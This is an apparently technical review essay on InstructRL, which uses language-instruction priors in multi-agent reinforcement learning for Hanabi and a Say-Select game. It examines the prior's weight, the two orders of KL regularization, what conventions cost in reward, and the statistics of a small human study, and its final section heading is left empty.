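Suppose one player keeps the trained policy while the other considers an alternative. At each history, the trained policy picks the action with the largest Q + λ log p, so no other action can have a Q-value more than λβ higher. Now let the deviating player adopt the alternative policy one move at a time, first only for the first move, then for the first two, and so on. Each step changes one more move, after which the player returns to the trained policy. The Q-value measures exactly the effect of such a change, so each step gains at most λβ. Over N moves by that player,

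gain ≤ λβN.

The rules of Hanabi give a rough value for N. After the deal, 40 cards remain in the deck, and each player has one more turn after the last card is drawn, so a game has at most 42 plays and discards. A perfect game has 25 plays, which leaves at most 17 discards and enough tokens for at most 29 hints. The total is at most 71 moves, or about 36 per player, though a weaker game with more discards can last longer. If N is 33, a plausible value for a high-scoring game, the limit at the final λ is 0.0094 × 33, or about 0.3 points. At the initial λ of 0.15, the limit is about 5 points, which is a strong reason to lower the weight during training.

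InstructPPO samples its actions, so it needs a slightly different calculation. The single-decision formula implies that the policy's average Q-value is at most λ log(1/p) below the best action's, where p is the prior probability of that action. In a position with two approved and fourteen rejected moves, each rejected move has a prior probability of 3.5% at β = 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.034 points at the final λ of 0.01. The limit over 33 such positions is about 1.1 points. Jacob and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for games in which two opponents each make a single move, with p as the anchor's smallest probability.

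A real Q-network will not satisfy the assumptions exactly, and its errors may well exceed 0.009 points. The calculation shows how little the prior itself distorts a player's choices by the end of training.

A small gain from deviating does not show that the pair is close to the best joint policy. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. They earn 1 point if both choose X, 10 if both choose Y and nothing if they differ. When both choose X, a player who switches alone loses a point, so neither can gain by deviating, but the pair scores 9 points less than it could. Similarly, an instruction could lead two Hanabi players to a mediocre convention that neither could improve on by switching alone, however small λ became. The possible loss depends on the convention, and measuring it requires the scores of trained teams.

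### Starting from a policy without conventions

Hu and Sadigh start their Hanabi agents from an off-belief learning (OBL) level 1 policy and continue training it with instructQ or instructPPO. They describe it as a policy that plays a card only when the facts show that the card is safe, and that mixes colour and rank hints to tell its partner which card to play. In the original OBL study, Hu and colleagues describe a slightly bolder player that mostly plays cards whose colour and rank it knows, but sometimes risks a life on a card of unknown colour when the odds are good.

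Hu and Sadigh give three reasons for this choice:

- The agents already know how to play, so training needs much less computation.
- Runs with different seeds converge to the same policy.
- The agents use both kinds of hint from the beginning, which makes regularization easier.

The last reason is how the prior works. Under the colour instruction, it favours playing any card that a colour hint points out. For a beginner whose partner hints at random, this would often lose a life, and a bonus of 0.15 points could not make up for that. An OBL level 1 partner tends to hint at cards that will soon be useful, so following its hints loses fewer lives and a small bonus is more likely to change the decision.

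Agents trained from this starting policy without a prior use a mixture of colour and rank hints, so the prior only has to shift that mixture toward one type.

### Shrinking the weight

Hu and Sadigh reduce λ as training progresses, which is known as annealing. InstructQ halves it every 50,000 mini-batches. InstructPPO lowers it by 0.008 every 50,000 mini-batches until it reaches 0.01, then trains for another 500,000 mini-batches at that value.

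| Mini-batches completed | InstructQ: λ | InstructQ: bonus in points | InstructPPO: λ | InstructPPO: bonus in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| 100,000 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| 150,000 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 200,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 250,000 | training ends | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |

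The bonus is λβ. For instructPPO, λβ is how much higher a rejected action's value must be than an approved action's for the two to be equally likely under the single-decision formula. InstructPPO's pull toward approved actions starts weaker than instructQ's but ends about twice as strong.

### Why an early push can last

A settled convention can sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose that after a colour hint, a share q of the hinted cards can be played immediately. Playing one gains a point if it fits and loses a point if it doesn't, and waiting scores nothing. The expected value of playing is then 2q − 1.

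At q = 0.45, playing is worth −0.1 points, so reward alone favours waiting. With a bonus of 0.15, the agent plays instead. Its partner learns that colour hints cause plays, and does better by giving them only for playable cards and using rank hints for cards to save. If q rises to 0.9 as a result, playing is worth 0.8 points and remains the better choice even if the bonus falls to 0.009 or zero.

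If the bonus had been 0.009 from the start, the agent would have waited. Its partner would have learned that colour hints don't lead to plays, and the pair could have settled on the opposite convention. Even a bonus of 0.15 is too small at q = 0.3, where playing loses 0.4 points. The bonus works when two conventions are nearly tied, which is another reason the starting policy matters.

Hu and Sadigh tested only part of this argument. As expected, their instructed agents ended up with the requested hinting styles even though λ had fallen almost to zero. However, they did not compare annealing λ with keeping it constant, train instructed Hanabi agents from scratch, or remove the prior completely and continue training. The results therefore don't show how much the larger early weight contributed compared with the small weight that remained.

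A separate experiment shows that the prior has to act during training. Hu and Sadigh took trained Q-learning agents, left their Q-values unchanged and added λ log p when the agents chose their moves. As λ grew, the agents' self-play scores fell steadily. Their best score with colour-instructed partners rose only from 21.86 to 22.04, and with rank-instructed partners from 21.13 to 21.30. Pairs of instructed agents score about 23.8, so adding the prior after training closed less than a tenth of the gap. The Q-values already reflected a partner who mixed both types of hint, and a bonus for following the instruction could not correct them.

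Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the message-free version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest. They found that starting self-play from a policy cloned from human games improved results with human-like agents, but the policy still drifted away from human-compatible play during training. They therefore regularized it toward human play throughout training.

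The difference may lie in whether the early behaviour is an equilibrium. People make mistakes, so a player can gain by deviating from a copy of their play, and self-play reinforces such deviations. In the Hanabi example, the bonus stays large until both players have adapted to each other, and neither can then gain by changing alone. If λ fell earlier, the convention could drift in Hanabi too.

Forkel and colleagues recommend trying a much wider range of strengths than usual for their reward for randomness, and evaluating cross-play as well as self-play. The same advice makes sense for tuning the weight λ.

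### Two orders of KL divergence

The KL divergence changes when its two distributions switch places. InstructPPO uses KL(π‖p), which averages over the agent's own actions. The opposite order,

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)),

averages over the prior's actions. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the first order as mode seeking, because the policy can concentrate on one likely option, and the second as mode covering, because it spreads the policy over all the main options.

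The difference matters when the prior allows several actions. Suppose it gives two plays, A and C, half the probability each. An agent that always plays A has a KL(π‖p) of log 2, or about 0.69, a modest and finite penalty. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, says that a policy can drop options in this way "without penalty". That is true of the dropped option's own term in the sum, but the remaining option's term grows. The KL(p‖π) penalty grows without limit as the agent drops C. It is about 1.6 when the agent still plays C 1% of the time, about 3.9 at 0.01%, and infinite at zero.

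The policies that result are also different. If λ KL(p‖π) is the penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) = λ p(a) / (μ − Q(a)),

where μ is the number above the highest Q-value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this formula in a study of language-model training. Suppose the agent has learned that A fits on its stack and that C is worth a point less. At λ = 0.05, this policy still plays C 2.4% of the time. Under instructPPO's order, the figure is about two in a billion. At λ = 0.01 the first policy still plays C 0.5% of the time.

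InstructPPO's order therefore suits a coarse prior like that of Hu and Sadigh. Such a prior often favors several plays when only one is sensible, and the agent should be free to drop the others. The opposite order would suit a prior whose options should all stay in use, such as one that represents the habits of different partners.

The evidence on how much the order matters is mixed and comes from other settings. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two orders when training a language model on mathematical reasoning. KL(π‖p) worked better, probably because the other order kept the model's choices too random. Jacob and colleagues used KL(π‖p) in their Diplomacy agent, while their search in chess and Go implicitly used KL(p‖π). They did not find the exact form critical, as long as the search had some reasonable pull toward human play.

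### Cross-entropy toward a single action

A prior can also name just one action at each history. Chirra and colleagues use such a prior, a game-playing program written by a coding agent, to guide a neural network during self-play. Their training loss is, in effect,

−J + λ E[−log π(a_code)],

where J is the self-play return, a_code is the program's action and λ = 0.2. Their printed formula adds the second term to J itself, but J is a return to maximize, so it needs a minus sign in a loss. The average runs over histories that the network itself reaches, which means that the program also gives advice in positions where its own play would not have led.

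The second term is a cross-entropy, which equals KL(p‖π) when p gives the program's action a probability of 1. The reverse, KL(π‖p), would not work with this prior. Since p gives every other action a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite whenever the network gave any of them a nonzero probability.

To see what the penalty does, consider again a single decision, where the program's action is worth g points less than the best one, and ignore the extra reward for randomness that Chirra and colleagues also use. If g is at most λ, the best policy always copies the program. If g is larger, it copies the program with probability λ/g. At λ = 0.2, when the program's action is one point worse, the policy still takes it 20% of the time. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, it copies the program until the gap exceeds 0.4 points.

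This penalty cannot represent a convention that allows several actions in the same situation. If cards A and C are both playable and the program plays A first, the loss penalises playing C, although a partner following the same convention might be equally happy with either. Hu and Sadigh's prior would allow both, and the reward would determine which one the agent plays. However, a program can specify which colour to hint, while their prior treats all colour hints the same. A single-action prior therefore conveys more of the convention, but also any arbitrary choices and mistakes in the program.

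## Which conventions training reaches and what they cost in reward

Before anyone played with the instructed agents, Hu and Sadigh checked which conventions the agents had learned and how many points they earned with copies of themselves. In Say-Select, the instructed pair learned the obvious code without losing any reward. In Hanabi, the agents relied mainly on the type of hint named in their instructions, and their average scores were 0 to 0.18 points lower than those of agents trained without the prior.

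### Ten runs of Say-Select

Say-Select is small enough for tabular Q-learning, which stores a Q-value for each action in each situation instead of using a neural network. Alice sees the value of every ball and Bob's last move. Bob sees Alice's last two numbers, which can form 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Bob learns with instructQ at λ = 0.25, while Alice uses ordinary Q-learning.

All ten runs ended with the same pair of policies. Alice names a ball worth +1 while one remains and otherwise repeats her last number. Bob quits in the five cases where her last two numbers match, and in the other 20 he takes the ball she named last. Q-learning with λ = 0 and otherwise the same settings produced arbitrary codes that earned the same reward.

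All ten runs found the obvious code. If each had picked one of the 120 one-to-one codes at random, the chance of even one finding it would be about 8%, so the prior clearly made the difference. Ten successes do not prove that it always works, since a method that succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in 18.

Alice learned the plain code without a prior of her own, because it was the one that earned points with Bob.

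### How Bob learned to quit

Bob's instruction doesn't mention quitting, and his prior favours taking the ball even when Alice repeats herself. Hu and Sadigh do not trace how the stop signal developed, but we can infer a likely explanation from the rewards.

Once Bob starts taking the balls Alice names, she has no reason to repeat a number while a good ball remains. When no good balls are left, she still has to say a number, because she has no word for "stop". Apart from Alice's random exploratory moves, repeated numbers therefore come mostly from turns when no good balls are left. A new number makes it more likely that a good ball remains, because Alice also uses new numbers to ask for the next good ball.

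After a repeated number, taking the ball loses a point and quitting loses nothing. After a new number, taking the ball often gains a point. Bob's Q-values come to reflect this difference, so Bob learns to quit on repeats first.

Alice then adapts to Bob. When no good balls are left, repeating her last number ends the game without loss, while any other number sends Bob to a bad ball. She learns to repeat, which makes the signal even more reliable. She doesn't observe her last number, but she can see which ball Bob took, and under the plain code that ball's number is the one she sent.

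### What the Hanabi agents score

Hu and Sadigh trained each Hanabi agent with three seeds. The ordinary Q-learning and PPO agents had the same starting policy and settings as the instructed ones, except that λ was 0.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | Self-play cost in points | Cost as a share of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 ± 0.05 | 23.77 ± 0.07 | – | – |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 ± 0.05 | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 0.7% |
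| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 ± 0.02 | 23.78 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.2% |
| PPO | 24.25 ± 0.01 | 24.25 ± 0.01 | – | – |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 ± 0.03 | 24.23 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 0.0% |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 ± 0.02 | 24.08 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.6% |

Assuming the two errors are independent standard errors, the uncertainty of each loss in reward is the square root of the sum of their squares. The errors are rough because each method had three runs. The 0.15-point loss for the rank-instructed PPO agents is clear. The 0.18-point loss for the colour-instructed Q-learning agents is about 2.5 times its error, just short of the usual significance threshold for such small samples.

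Neither convention lowers the score consistently. Colour agents lose points under Q-learning but not under PPO, and rank agents do the reverse. The losses probably have more to do with the details of training than with the conventions, because if hinting by colour limited what a team could score, the colour-instructed PPO agents should have lost points too. The instructQ agents lose no points in cross-play between seeds.

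The losses look small as a share of 25 points partly because the starting policy already played well. That policy, OBL level 1, scored 20.92 points in the original study by Hu and colleagues. Starting from it, ordinary Q-learning gained about 3.0 points and colour-instructed Q-learning about 2.9, so the prior reduced the improvement by roughly 6%.

The ordinary agents are also not the best possible Hanabi players. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that the best two-player self-play score at the time was 24.62, reached by combining Q-learning with search. The table shows how much reward agents lose with the prior compared with ordinary training from the same start, and a better strategy might conflict more with the instruction.

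### Which hints lead to which plays

Similar scores could mean that the agents had ignored their instructions, so Hu and Sadigh also examined how they played. They recorded 1,000 self-play games and tabulated how often each type of hint preceded a play from each position in the partner's hand. Hu and colleagues had used similar tables in the Other-Play study to decipher private codes. All the agents mostly hinted at their partner's newest cards and played their own newest cards. The ordinary Q-learning agents used both colour and rank hints to prompt plays, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the type their instruction named.

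Hu and Sadigh label these tables as conditional probabilities, but they divide each count by the total for all pairs. A high value can therefore mean only that the hint is common. Suppose an agent gives 800 colour hints and 200 rank hints, and its partner plays a card after 80% of each. The table would show four times as many plays after colour hints, although both hints had the same effect. The tables show which hints the agents use to prompt plays, but not how a colour agent would respond to a human partner who often hints ranks.

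In a second check, Hu and Sadigh sorted the played cards by whether the player knew the colour, the rank, both or neither, because a card played after a hint is not necessarily the card the hint pointed to. Players can learn these facts from hints or by counting the visible cards. All the agents knew the colour, the rank or both for at least 98% of the cards they played, and the instructed agents relied much more on the type of information named in their instructions.

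The OBL study applied the same measure to other agents. More than 60% of the cards level 1 played were known by both colour and rank. At higher levels, the shares known only by colour and only by rank became more equal, much as in a model of human play. A strongly colour-based agent is therefore less like the average player in those records. It is meant to follow an agreement with one partner, not to imitate people in general.

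Neither check measures how much a player reads into a hint beyond its literal content. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, offer a measure of this called the "convention gap". They calculate each play's exact probability of failure from the hints and the visible cards, average these probabilities, and subtract the actual failure rate. If plays that are expected to fail 50% of the time fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points.

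| Players | Gap just after a colour hint | Gap just after a rank hint |
|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| OBL, level 5 | 40.3 | 11.9 |
| People on an online Hanabi site | 40.9 | 20.1 |

People and level 5 agents both show a larger gap after colour hints than after rank hints. This fits the colour-based style, but the gap may also be smaller after rank hints because a rank hint alone more often makes a play safe. The same measure could provide a sharper test of the instructed agents. A colour agent should have a much larger gap after colour hints than a rank agent, and a smaller one after rank hints.

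Hu and Sadigh's checks also leave out the other half of the colour-based convention, in which rank hints mark cards to save. The instruction doesn't mention saving cards, and the published tables cover only hints followed by plays.

### Why separate runs agree

The instructed agents play well with agents from other seeds, but so do agents trained with PPO and no prior, which score 24.25 both in self-play and between seeds. The prior therefore does not explain the agreement, which Hu and Sadigh attribute to the shared OBL starting policy.

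Agreement doesn't require that starting policy either. Forkel and colleagues trained PPO agents from scratch with a reward for randomness, set at two sizes. With the smaller reward, the agents scored 24.51 in self-play but 15.45 when paired with agents from other seeds. With a reward five times as large, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 with agents from other seeds.

Agreement between training seeds may be of little use to people. Chirra and colleagues tested agents trained with the larger reward, which scored 24.43 points when paired with agents from other seeds but 4.41 with a bot that follows the H-group conventions used by online players.

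The prior changed which convention the runs agreed on. The ordinary, colour-instructed and rank-instructed agents all started from the same policy, and agents within each group agreed with each other. Yet ordinary Q-learning agents scored roughly two to three points less with instructed partners than those partners scored with agents given the same instruction. Hu and Sadigh don't report how colour-instructed agents score with rank-instructed ones, which would show directly how different the two conventions are.

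Three seeds are also a small sample. If 20% of runs ended in a different convention, a sample of three would miss it about half the time. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, so a small sample can miss some of them. A small sample can also exaggerate a rare failure, since one bad run out of three affects two of the three pairings.

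Their main result is more reassuring. They varied the network design and other technical details of Other-Play in the game Yokai and kept 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Cross-play between seeds therefore predicted cross-play between implementations well, at least for this method in this game. With InstructRL, the wording of the instruction can also vary, though Hu and Sadigh's tests of faulty priors suggest that small errors matter little.

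### Adding the prior to a finished agent

Training a new agent for every instruction takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a trained agent could take its partner's instruction just before play. When Hu and Sadigh added the prior to a trained Q-learning agent this way, its self-play scores fell, and its best scores with instructed partners rose by only 0.18 points for colour and 0.17 for rank. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1 points, and choosing the best of several values of λ tends to exaggerate the gains. Hu and Sadigh add that finding the right λ would take many games with the new partner. For example, if single-game scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, measuring a gain of 0.17 points with a standard error half that size would take about 1,100 games with the prior and as many without it.

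The shortcut fails because a convention has two halves, one for giving signals and one for reading them. Suppose a player needs to tell a partner either to play a card or to save it. With probability s the player uses the colour-based code, and otherwise the rank-based one. With probability r the partner reads the hint by the colour-based code, and otherwise by the rank-based one. The chance that they understand each other is

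sr + (1 − s)(1 − r).

If s is ½, the result is ½ for any r. Neither the speaker nor the listener gains anything by switching to the colour code while the other still uses both codes equally often. If both switch completely, they always understand each other.

A colour-instructed partner already gives and reads colour hints as signals to play. The prior helps the old agent respond to these hints but helps less with giving them, because it makes colour hints more likely without indicating which colour to name. The Q-values still rank the hints as if the partner used a mixed code, so some of the agent's colour hints will point to cards that are not ready to play, and the partner may play them.

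Say-Select shows the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a pair has learned the shifted code, in which "three" means ball 2. If a strong prior then makes Bob take ball 3 instead, Alice's requests will fail until she learns the plain code. A prior for Bob alone was enough because Alice can adapt during training. If her policy is already fixed, the team only does worse when Bob reads the instruction correctly.

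### When a convention costs reward

A prior can choose between equally good conventions, or it can favour one that earns less than the best available. Let J* be the highest possible self-play score and J_C the highest score of any team that follows convention C. The true cost of the convention is

c = J* − J_C.

In Say-Select, all 120 one-to-one codes can reach the maximum reward, so c = 0 and the prior only breaks a tie. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds an explicit tie-breaking rule to Other-Play, so that separate agents choose the same policy from those with equally high Other-Play scores. The rule doesn't reduce the score by Other-Play's own measure, because it chooses only among the best policies. InstructRL doesn't guarantee this, because its prior also affects choices between actions of different value.

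In Hanabi, the true cost is harder to determine because nobody knows J* or J_C exactly. Suppose ordinary training falls short of J* by d₀ points and instructed training falls short of J_C by d_C points. The difference between their scores is then

c + d_C − d₀.

If the prior also made learning easier, training could reach a worse convention with no measured loss of reward. The small differences in Hanabi are consistent with conventions that earn nearly the same reward, but they do not prove that c is zero.

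In a simple game from Forkel and colleagues, a convention can be worth having even though it lowers reward in self-play. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1 point. Self-play earns 2 points by settling on the first or second action, but separately trained agents make opposite choices half the time and average 0. An instruction to choose the third action would lower the self-play score from 2 to 1 and raise the average score with separately trained partners from 0 to 1.

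The prior must influence training early to produce this result. If the partner chooses the first action with probability x and the second with probability y, the first action is worth x − 3y points more than the third. Against a partner who always chooses the first action, that advantage is 1 point, which instructQ's initial bonus of 0.15 in Hanabi is too small to overcome. If the partner still chooses the first two equally often, the third action is already the best choice. Once both players always choose the third action, neither gains by switching alone, so the loss of 1 point can remain even as λ approaches zero.

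Other instructions that would reduce reward don't survive training. Under Hu and Sadigh's colour prior, a player should play every card that a colour hint points to, even when the player can tell that the card won't fit. Following the prior in those cases would lose a life, so the agent learns to ignore it. An instruction can therefore seem to reduce reward very little, partly because the agent doesn't follow it where doing so would lose a lot of reward.

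A short instruction may also reduce reward less because agents can find other ways to convey the same information. Fukushima and Puphal prevented OBL agents from making certain plays that depended on conventions, without retraining them. Blocking one type of play lowered the score little more than blocking equally common plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several types together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77. A long set of conventions could similarly reduce reward by more than the sum of its rules' separate effects, although agents trained with those rules from the beginning might find better substitutes.

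### A harder test

The conventions tested earn exactly the same reward in Say-Select and appear to earn nearly the same in Hanabi. A harder test needs a strategy that scores better than the requested convention but is difficult for people to follow. Hat guessing is such a strategy in Hanabi with three or more players.

In hat guessing, a hint encodes recommendations for several players at once. Suppose Alice wants to recommend action 3 to Bob and action 6 to Cara, from a list numbered 0 to 7. She adds the numbers to get 9, subtracts 8 to stay within the list, and gives the hint that stands for 1. Bob can see Cara's cards and work out that her recommendation is 6, so he knows his own must be 3, since 3 + 6 − 8 = 1. Cara works out hers the same way.

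Bard and colleagues call hat guessing "not very intuitive for human players", though people could learn it. Bots that use this convention held the best self-play scores for three or more players, between 24.83 and 24.96, in the list in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* An instruction to play the cards whose colour a partner names would conflict with hat guessing, because the colour may be part of a code and not a signal to play those cards.

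Tests in larger games would also show whether a prior can make separate runs agree without an OBL starting policy. When Forkel and colleagues trained agents from scratch with the smaller reward for randomness, agents from separate runs were almost completely incompatible.

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

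If instructed agents trained from scratch agreed under these conditions, their agreement would be due to the prior. The experiment would need to test several values of λ and, for each, compare the points lost in self-play with the points gained with partners who follow the instruction.

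## What happened when people played with the instructed agents

Hu and Sadigh asked ten people to play Hanabi with their agents. The participants averaged 18.70 points with an instructQ agent when they had read its instruction and 7.80 when they had not. They averaged 9.80 with the ordinary Q-learning agent, which nobody described to them. Knowing the convention seems to have helped people a great deal. There is no sign in the results that training with the prior helped people who did not know the convention.

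### Three games each

Each participant played one game with each of three agents, in random order:

- the Q-learning agent, which had no prior
- one of the two instructQ agents (colour or rank), without seeing its instruction
- the other instructQ agent, after reading its instruction

A participant who met the colour agent without an explanation therefore read the rank agent's instruction, and vice versa.

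| Agent | Mean score ± standard error | Games lost | Mean of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| InstructQ, instruction not shown | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The instructions describe only the agent's side of the convention. A participant who read the colour instruction knew how to make the agent play a card, but had to infer that the agent's own colour hints were probably signals to play.

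After reading the instruction and playing, participants gave 6.00 ± 0.24 on a seven-point scale to the statement that the bot's strategy satisfied its instruction, and 6.20 ± 0.31 to the statement that the instruction helped them collaborate. They also rated how easy each of the three agents was to understand, how predictable it was and how much they trusted it. The instructQ agents did better on all three when participants had read the instruction, although the policies were the same.

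These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants may have judged an agent partly by the result of the game, and the team lost far more often without the instruction. Nobody rated how well the Q-learning agent's play fitted the colour instruction, so the score of 6.00 has no baseline.

Hu and Sadigh do not report how they recruited the participants, how much Hanabi the participants had played before, or how many of them read each instruction.

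### Where the points came from

A team that loses all three lives scores zero, so all 98 points from the ten Q-learning games came from the five games that the teams did not lose, an average of 19.6 per game. For instructQ, the average over games not lost was 19.5 (78/4) without the instruction and 20.8 (187/9) with it.

Nearly all of the gain came from avoiding these collapses. If the teams without the instruction had lost only one game in ten and still averaged 19.5 in the rest, they would have averaged 17.55 overall. That increase of 9.75 points accounts for most of the 10.9-point gap between the two instructQ conditions.

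The remaining difference of 1.3 points, between 19.5 and 20.8, could easily be due to chance. If Hu and Sadigh used the usual formula for the standard errors in the table, scores in the completed games had standard deviations of about 3.0 points without the instruction and 2.2 with it. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.7 points.

Scoring a lost game as zero also magnifies the effect of small differences in play. Suppose a team tries to play 22 cards and each attempt fails with the same probability, independently of the others. The team loses if three or more attempts fail.

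| Chance that an attempt fails | Chance of losing the game |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 12% | 50% |
| 14% | 61% |

These figures match the observed rates of one, five and six lost games in ten. The calculation treats mistakes as independent, although a player who misunderstands a convention will repeat the error. Still, it shows that the instruction could have more than doubled the score by preventing about two failed plays per game. Hu and Sadigh do not report the number of lives lost or the cards on the stacks when a team collapsed, which would measure the effect more directly.

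The instructQ agents score about 23.8 when playing with themselves, roughly five points more than with participants who had been given the instruction. The single lost game accounts for about two of those points, and lower scores in the other nine games account for the remaining three.

### How certain the differences are

If the conditions were independent, the standard error of a difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

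| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructQ: instruction shown − not shown | 10.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| InstructQ with instruction − Q-learning | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| InstructQ without instruction − Q-learning | −2.0 | 4.7 | −0.4 |

The first difference is fairly strong evidence that reading the instruction helped. The second is weaker evidence. The third is very weak evidence either way, because two standard errors on either side of it span about −11 to +7 points. The prior could have helped uninformed partners substantially, or harmed them, without this study detecting it.

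The scores cluster at zero and around 20, so a test that counts only lost games is a useful check. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least as uneven as one loss against six would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as one loss against five would occur 14% of the time. Both calculations ignore that the same people played in each condition.

Paired results would subtract each participant's score with one agent from their score with the other. If some participants were weak players who lost with either agent, this would remove that source of noise. The published totals limit how much pairing could change the result, because only one person lost with the instruction. If that person also lost without it, the 10.9-point difference is about 3.2 standard errors. If they did well without it, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. By the same reasoning, the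 advantage over Q-learning is between 2.0 and 2.6 standard errors.

Results for each person would also show any effects of order. A participant who reads the colour instruction and then meets the rank agent without an explanation may carry the colour convention over to it. Because the two conventions give hints opposite meanings, this would lower the unexplained agent's score for a reason unrelated to how intuitive its play is. Randomising the order does not remove the problem, since the game with the instruction still comes before the unexplained one about half the time. The six possible orders and two ways of assigning the colour and rank agents also make 12 combinations for ten people. One style may be easier for people than the other, and in such a small sample an uneven assignment could affect the comparison.

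### Easy to describe or easy to guess

The prior could help people in two ways. It could make the agent play in a way that people find natural, so that they would do better without any explanation. Or it could make the agent follow a rule simple enough to state in a sentence, so that people would do better once they had read it.

A policy is intuitive if a stranger can follow it without being told how it works, and describable if a short text accurately predicts its behaviour. The obvious code in Say-Select is both. The code that shifts every number by one is describable, since "I take the ball one below the number you say" covers nearly all of it, but few people would guess it.

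Hu and Sadigh base their method partly on the observation that people coordinate better with a policy they can summarize concisely. Their Hanabi agents play by colour or by rank. Both styles are easy to describe, but a new partner can't know in advance which one an agent uses.

In the earlier model of play and save hints, when an agent sticks to one code, a listener who knows the code always understands it, and a listener who has to guess understands it half the time. When an agent uses both codes equally often, either listener understands it half the time. Training an agent toward one code therefore greatly helps people who know the code but, on average, doesn't help people who have to guess.

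The study's results follow this pattern, though the comparison without instructions is too imprecise to confirm it. Research on other kinds of AI assistance also supports describing the AI's behavior to people. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers told people how well a model performed on particular groups of cases. Across three domains and 225 participants, these descriptions could significantly improve how well person and model performed together, because people corrected more of the model's failures and relied on it more where it was accurate. However, those participants were using the AI to help them make decisions and did not have to agree with it on what signals meant.

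A longer explanation is not always better. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested people who worked with an AI teammate whose policy they could inspect in simplified form. Novices benefited from the extra awareness but were also prone to mental overload, and the benefits depended strongly on who was in the team. An instruction of one or two sentences probably avoids most of that burden. The prior may be useful because training with it produces an agent whose convention can be stated that briefly.

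### The missing condition

Hu and Sadigh varied whether the agent trained with a prior and whether the participant had a description of the agent's convention. They tested three of the four combinations.

| | No description | Description shown |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent | 9.80 | not tested |
| InstructQ agent | 7.80 | 18.70 |

Testing people with a Q-learning agent that had been described to them would show how much the prior adds when the partner is informed. If people scored about 18.7, the description alone would explain the gain, and the training would not need to change. If they still scored about 10, the description would help only with an agent trained to fit it. The existing results are compatible with either outcome.

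Filling the cell requires a description of what the Q-learning agent does, which is harder to write than it sounds. The instructQ agents' descriptions existed before training, and training pulled the agents toward them. The Q-learning agent learned its convention without any text, and it uses both colour and rank hints to prompt plays. Hu and Sadigh's play statistics suggest a first attempt: "A colour hint or a rank hint usually means that you should play your newest card." This is as short as the colour instruction, so it may be possible to describe a mixed style. But it leaves out when a hint means "save this card", and statistics averaged over 1,000 games hide any exceptions that depend on the stacks or on earlier hints.

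A poor description would make the comparison unfair. Researchers could first check each candidate description by asking readers to use it to predict the agent's next move, or by pairing the agent with a simple bot that follows it. They could then give participants the best description.

Some methods for explaining a finished policy could help with the writing. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes one for collaborative games. The researchers identified landmark states in a strategy, translated them into ordinary language and had ChatGPT describe what happened between them. They added text after many users in pilot studies asked for it. The method suits a strategy with visible stages, such as a route through a maze. In Hanabi, the difficulty is understanding what a hint means, which a list of successive positions may not reveal.

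Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, instead show a language model an agent's highest- and lowest-scoring games and ask it for the rule behind the good ones. With a fully trained Hanabi agent, this comparison might identify something other than the agent's convention, because the agent uses the same convention in its good and bad games, and many of its bad games result from an unlucky deal. Comparing its games with those of the colour agent would be more likely to reveal the convention.

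Two easier controls need no new description. The first is to show the colour instruction to people who then play with the Q-learning agent. If the participants were beginners, the instruction may have helped them simply as advice, because it gave them a basic plan of hinting at cards and playing the cards that hints point to. That advice should help with any competent agent. The second is to show the colour instruction to people who play with the rank agent. If the benefit depends on the instruction matching the agent's behaviour, these people should do worse than people shown no instruction.

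### Later tests with people

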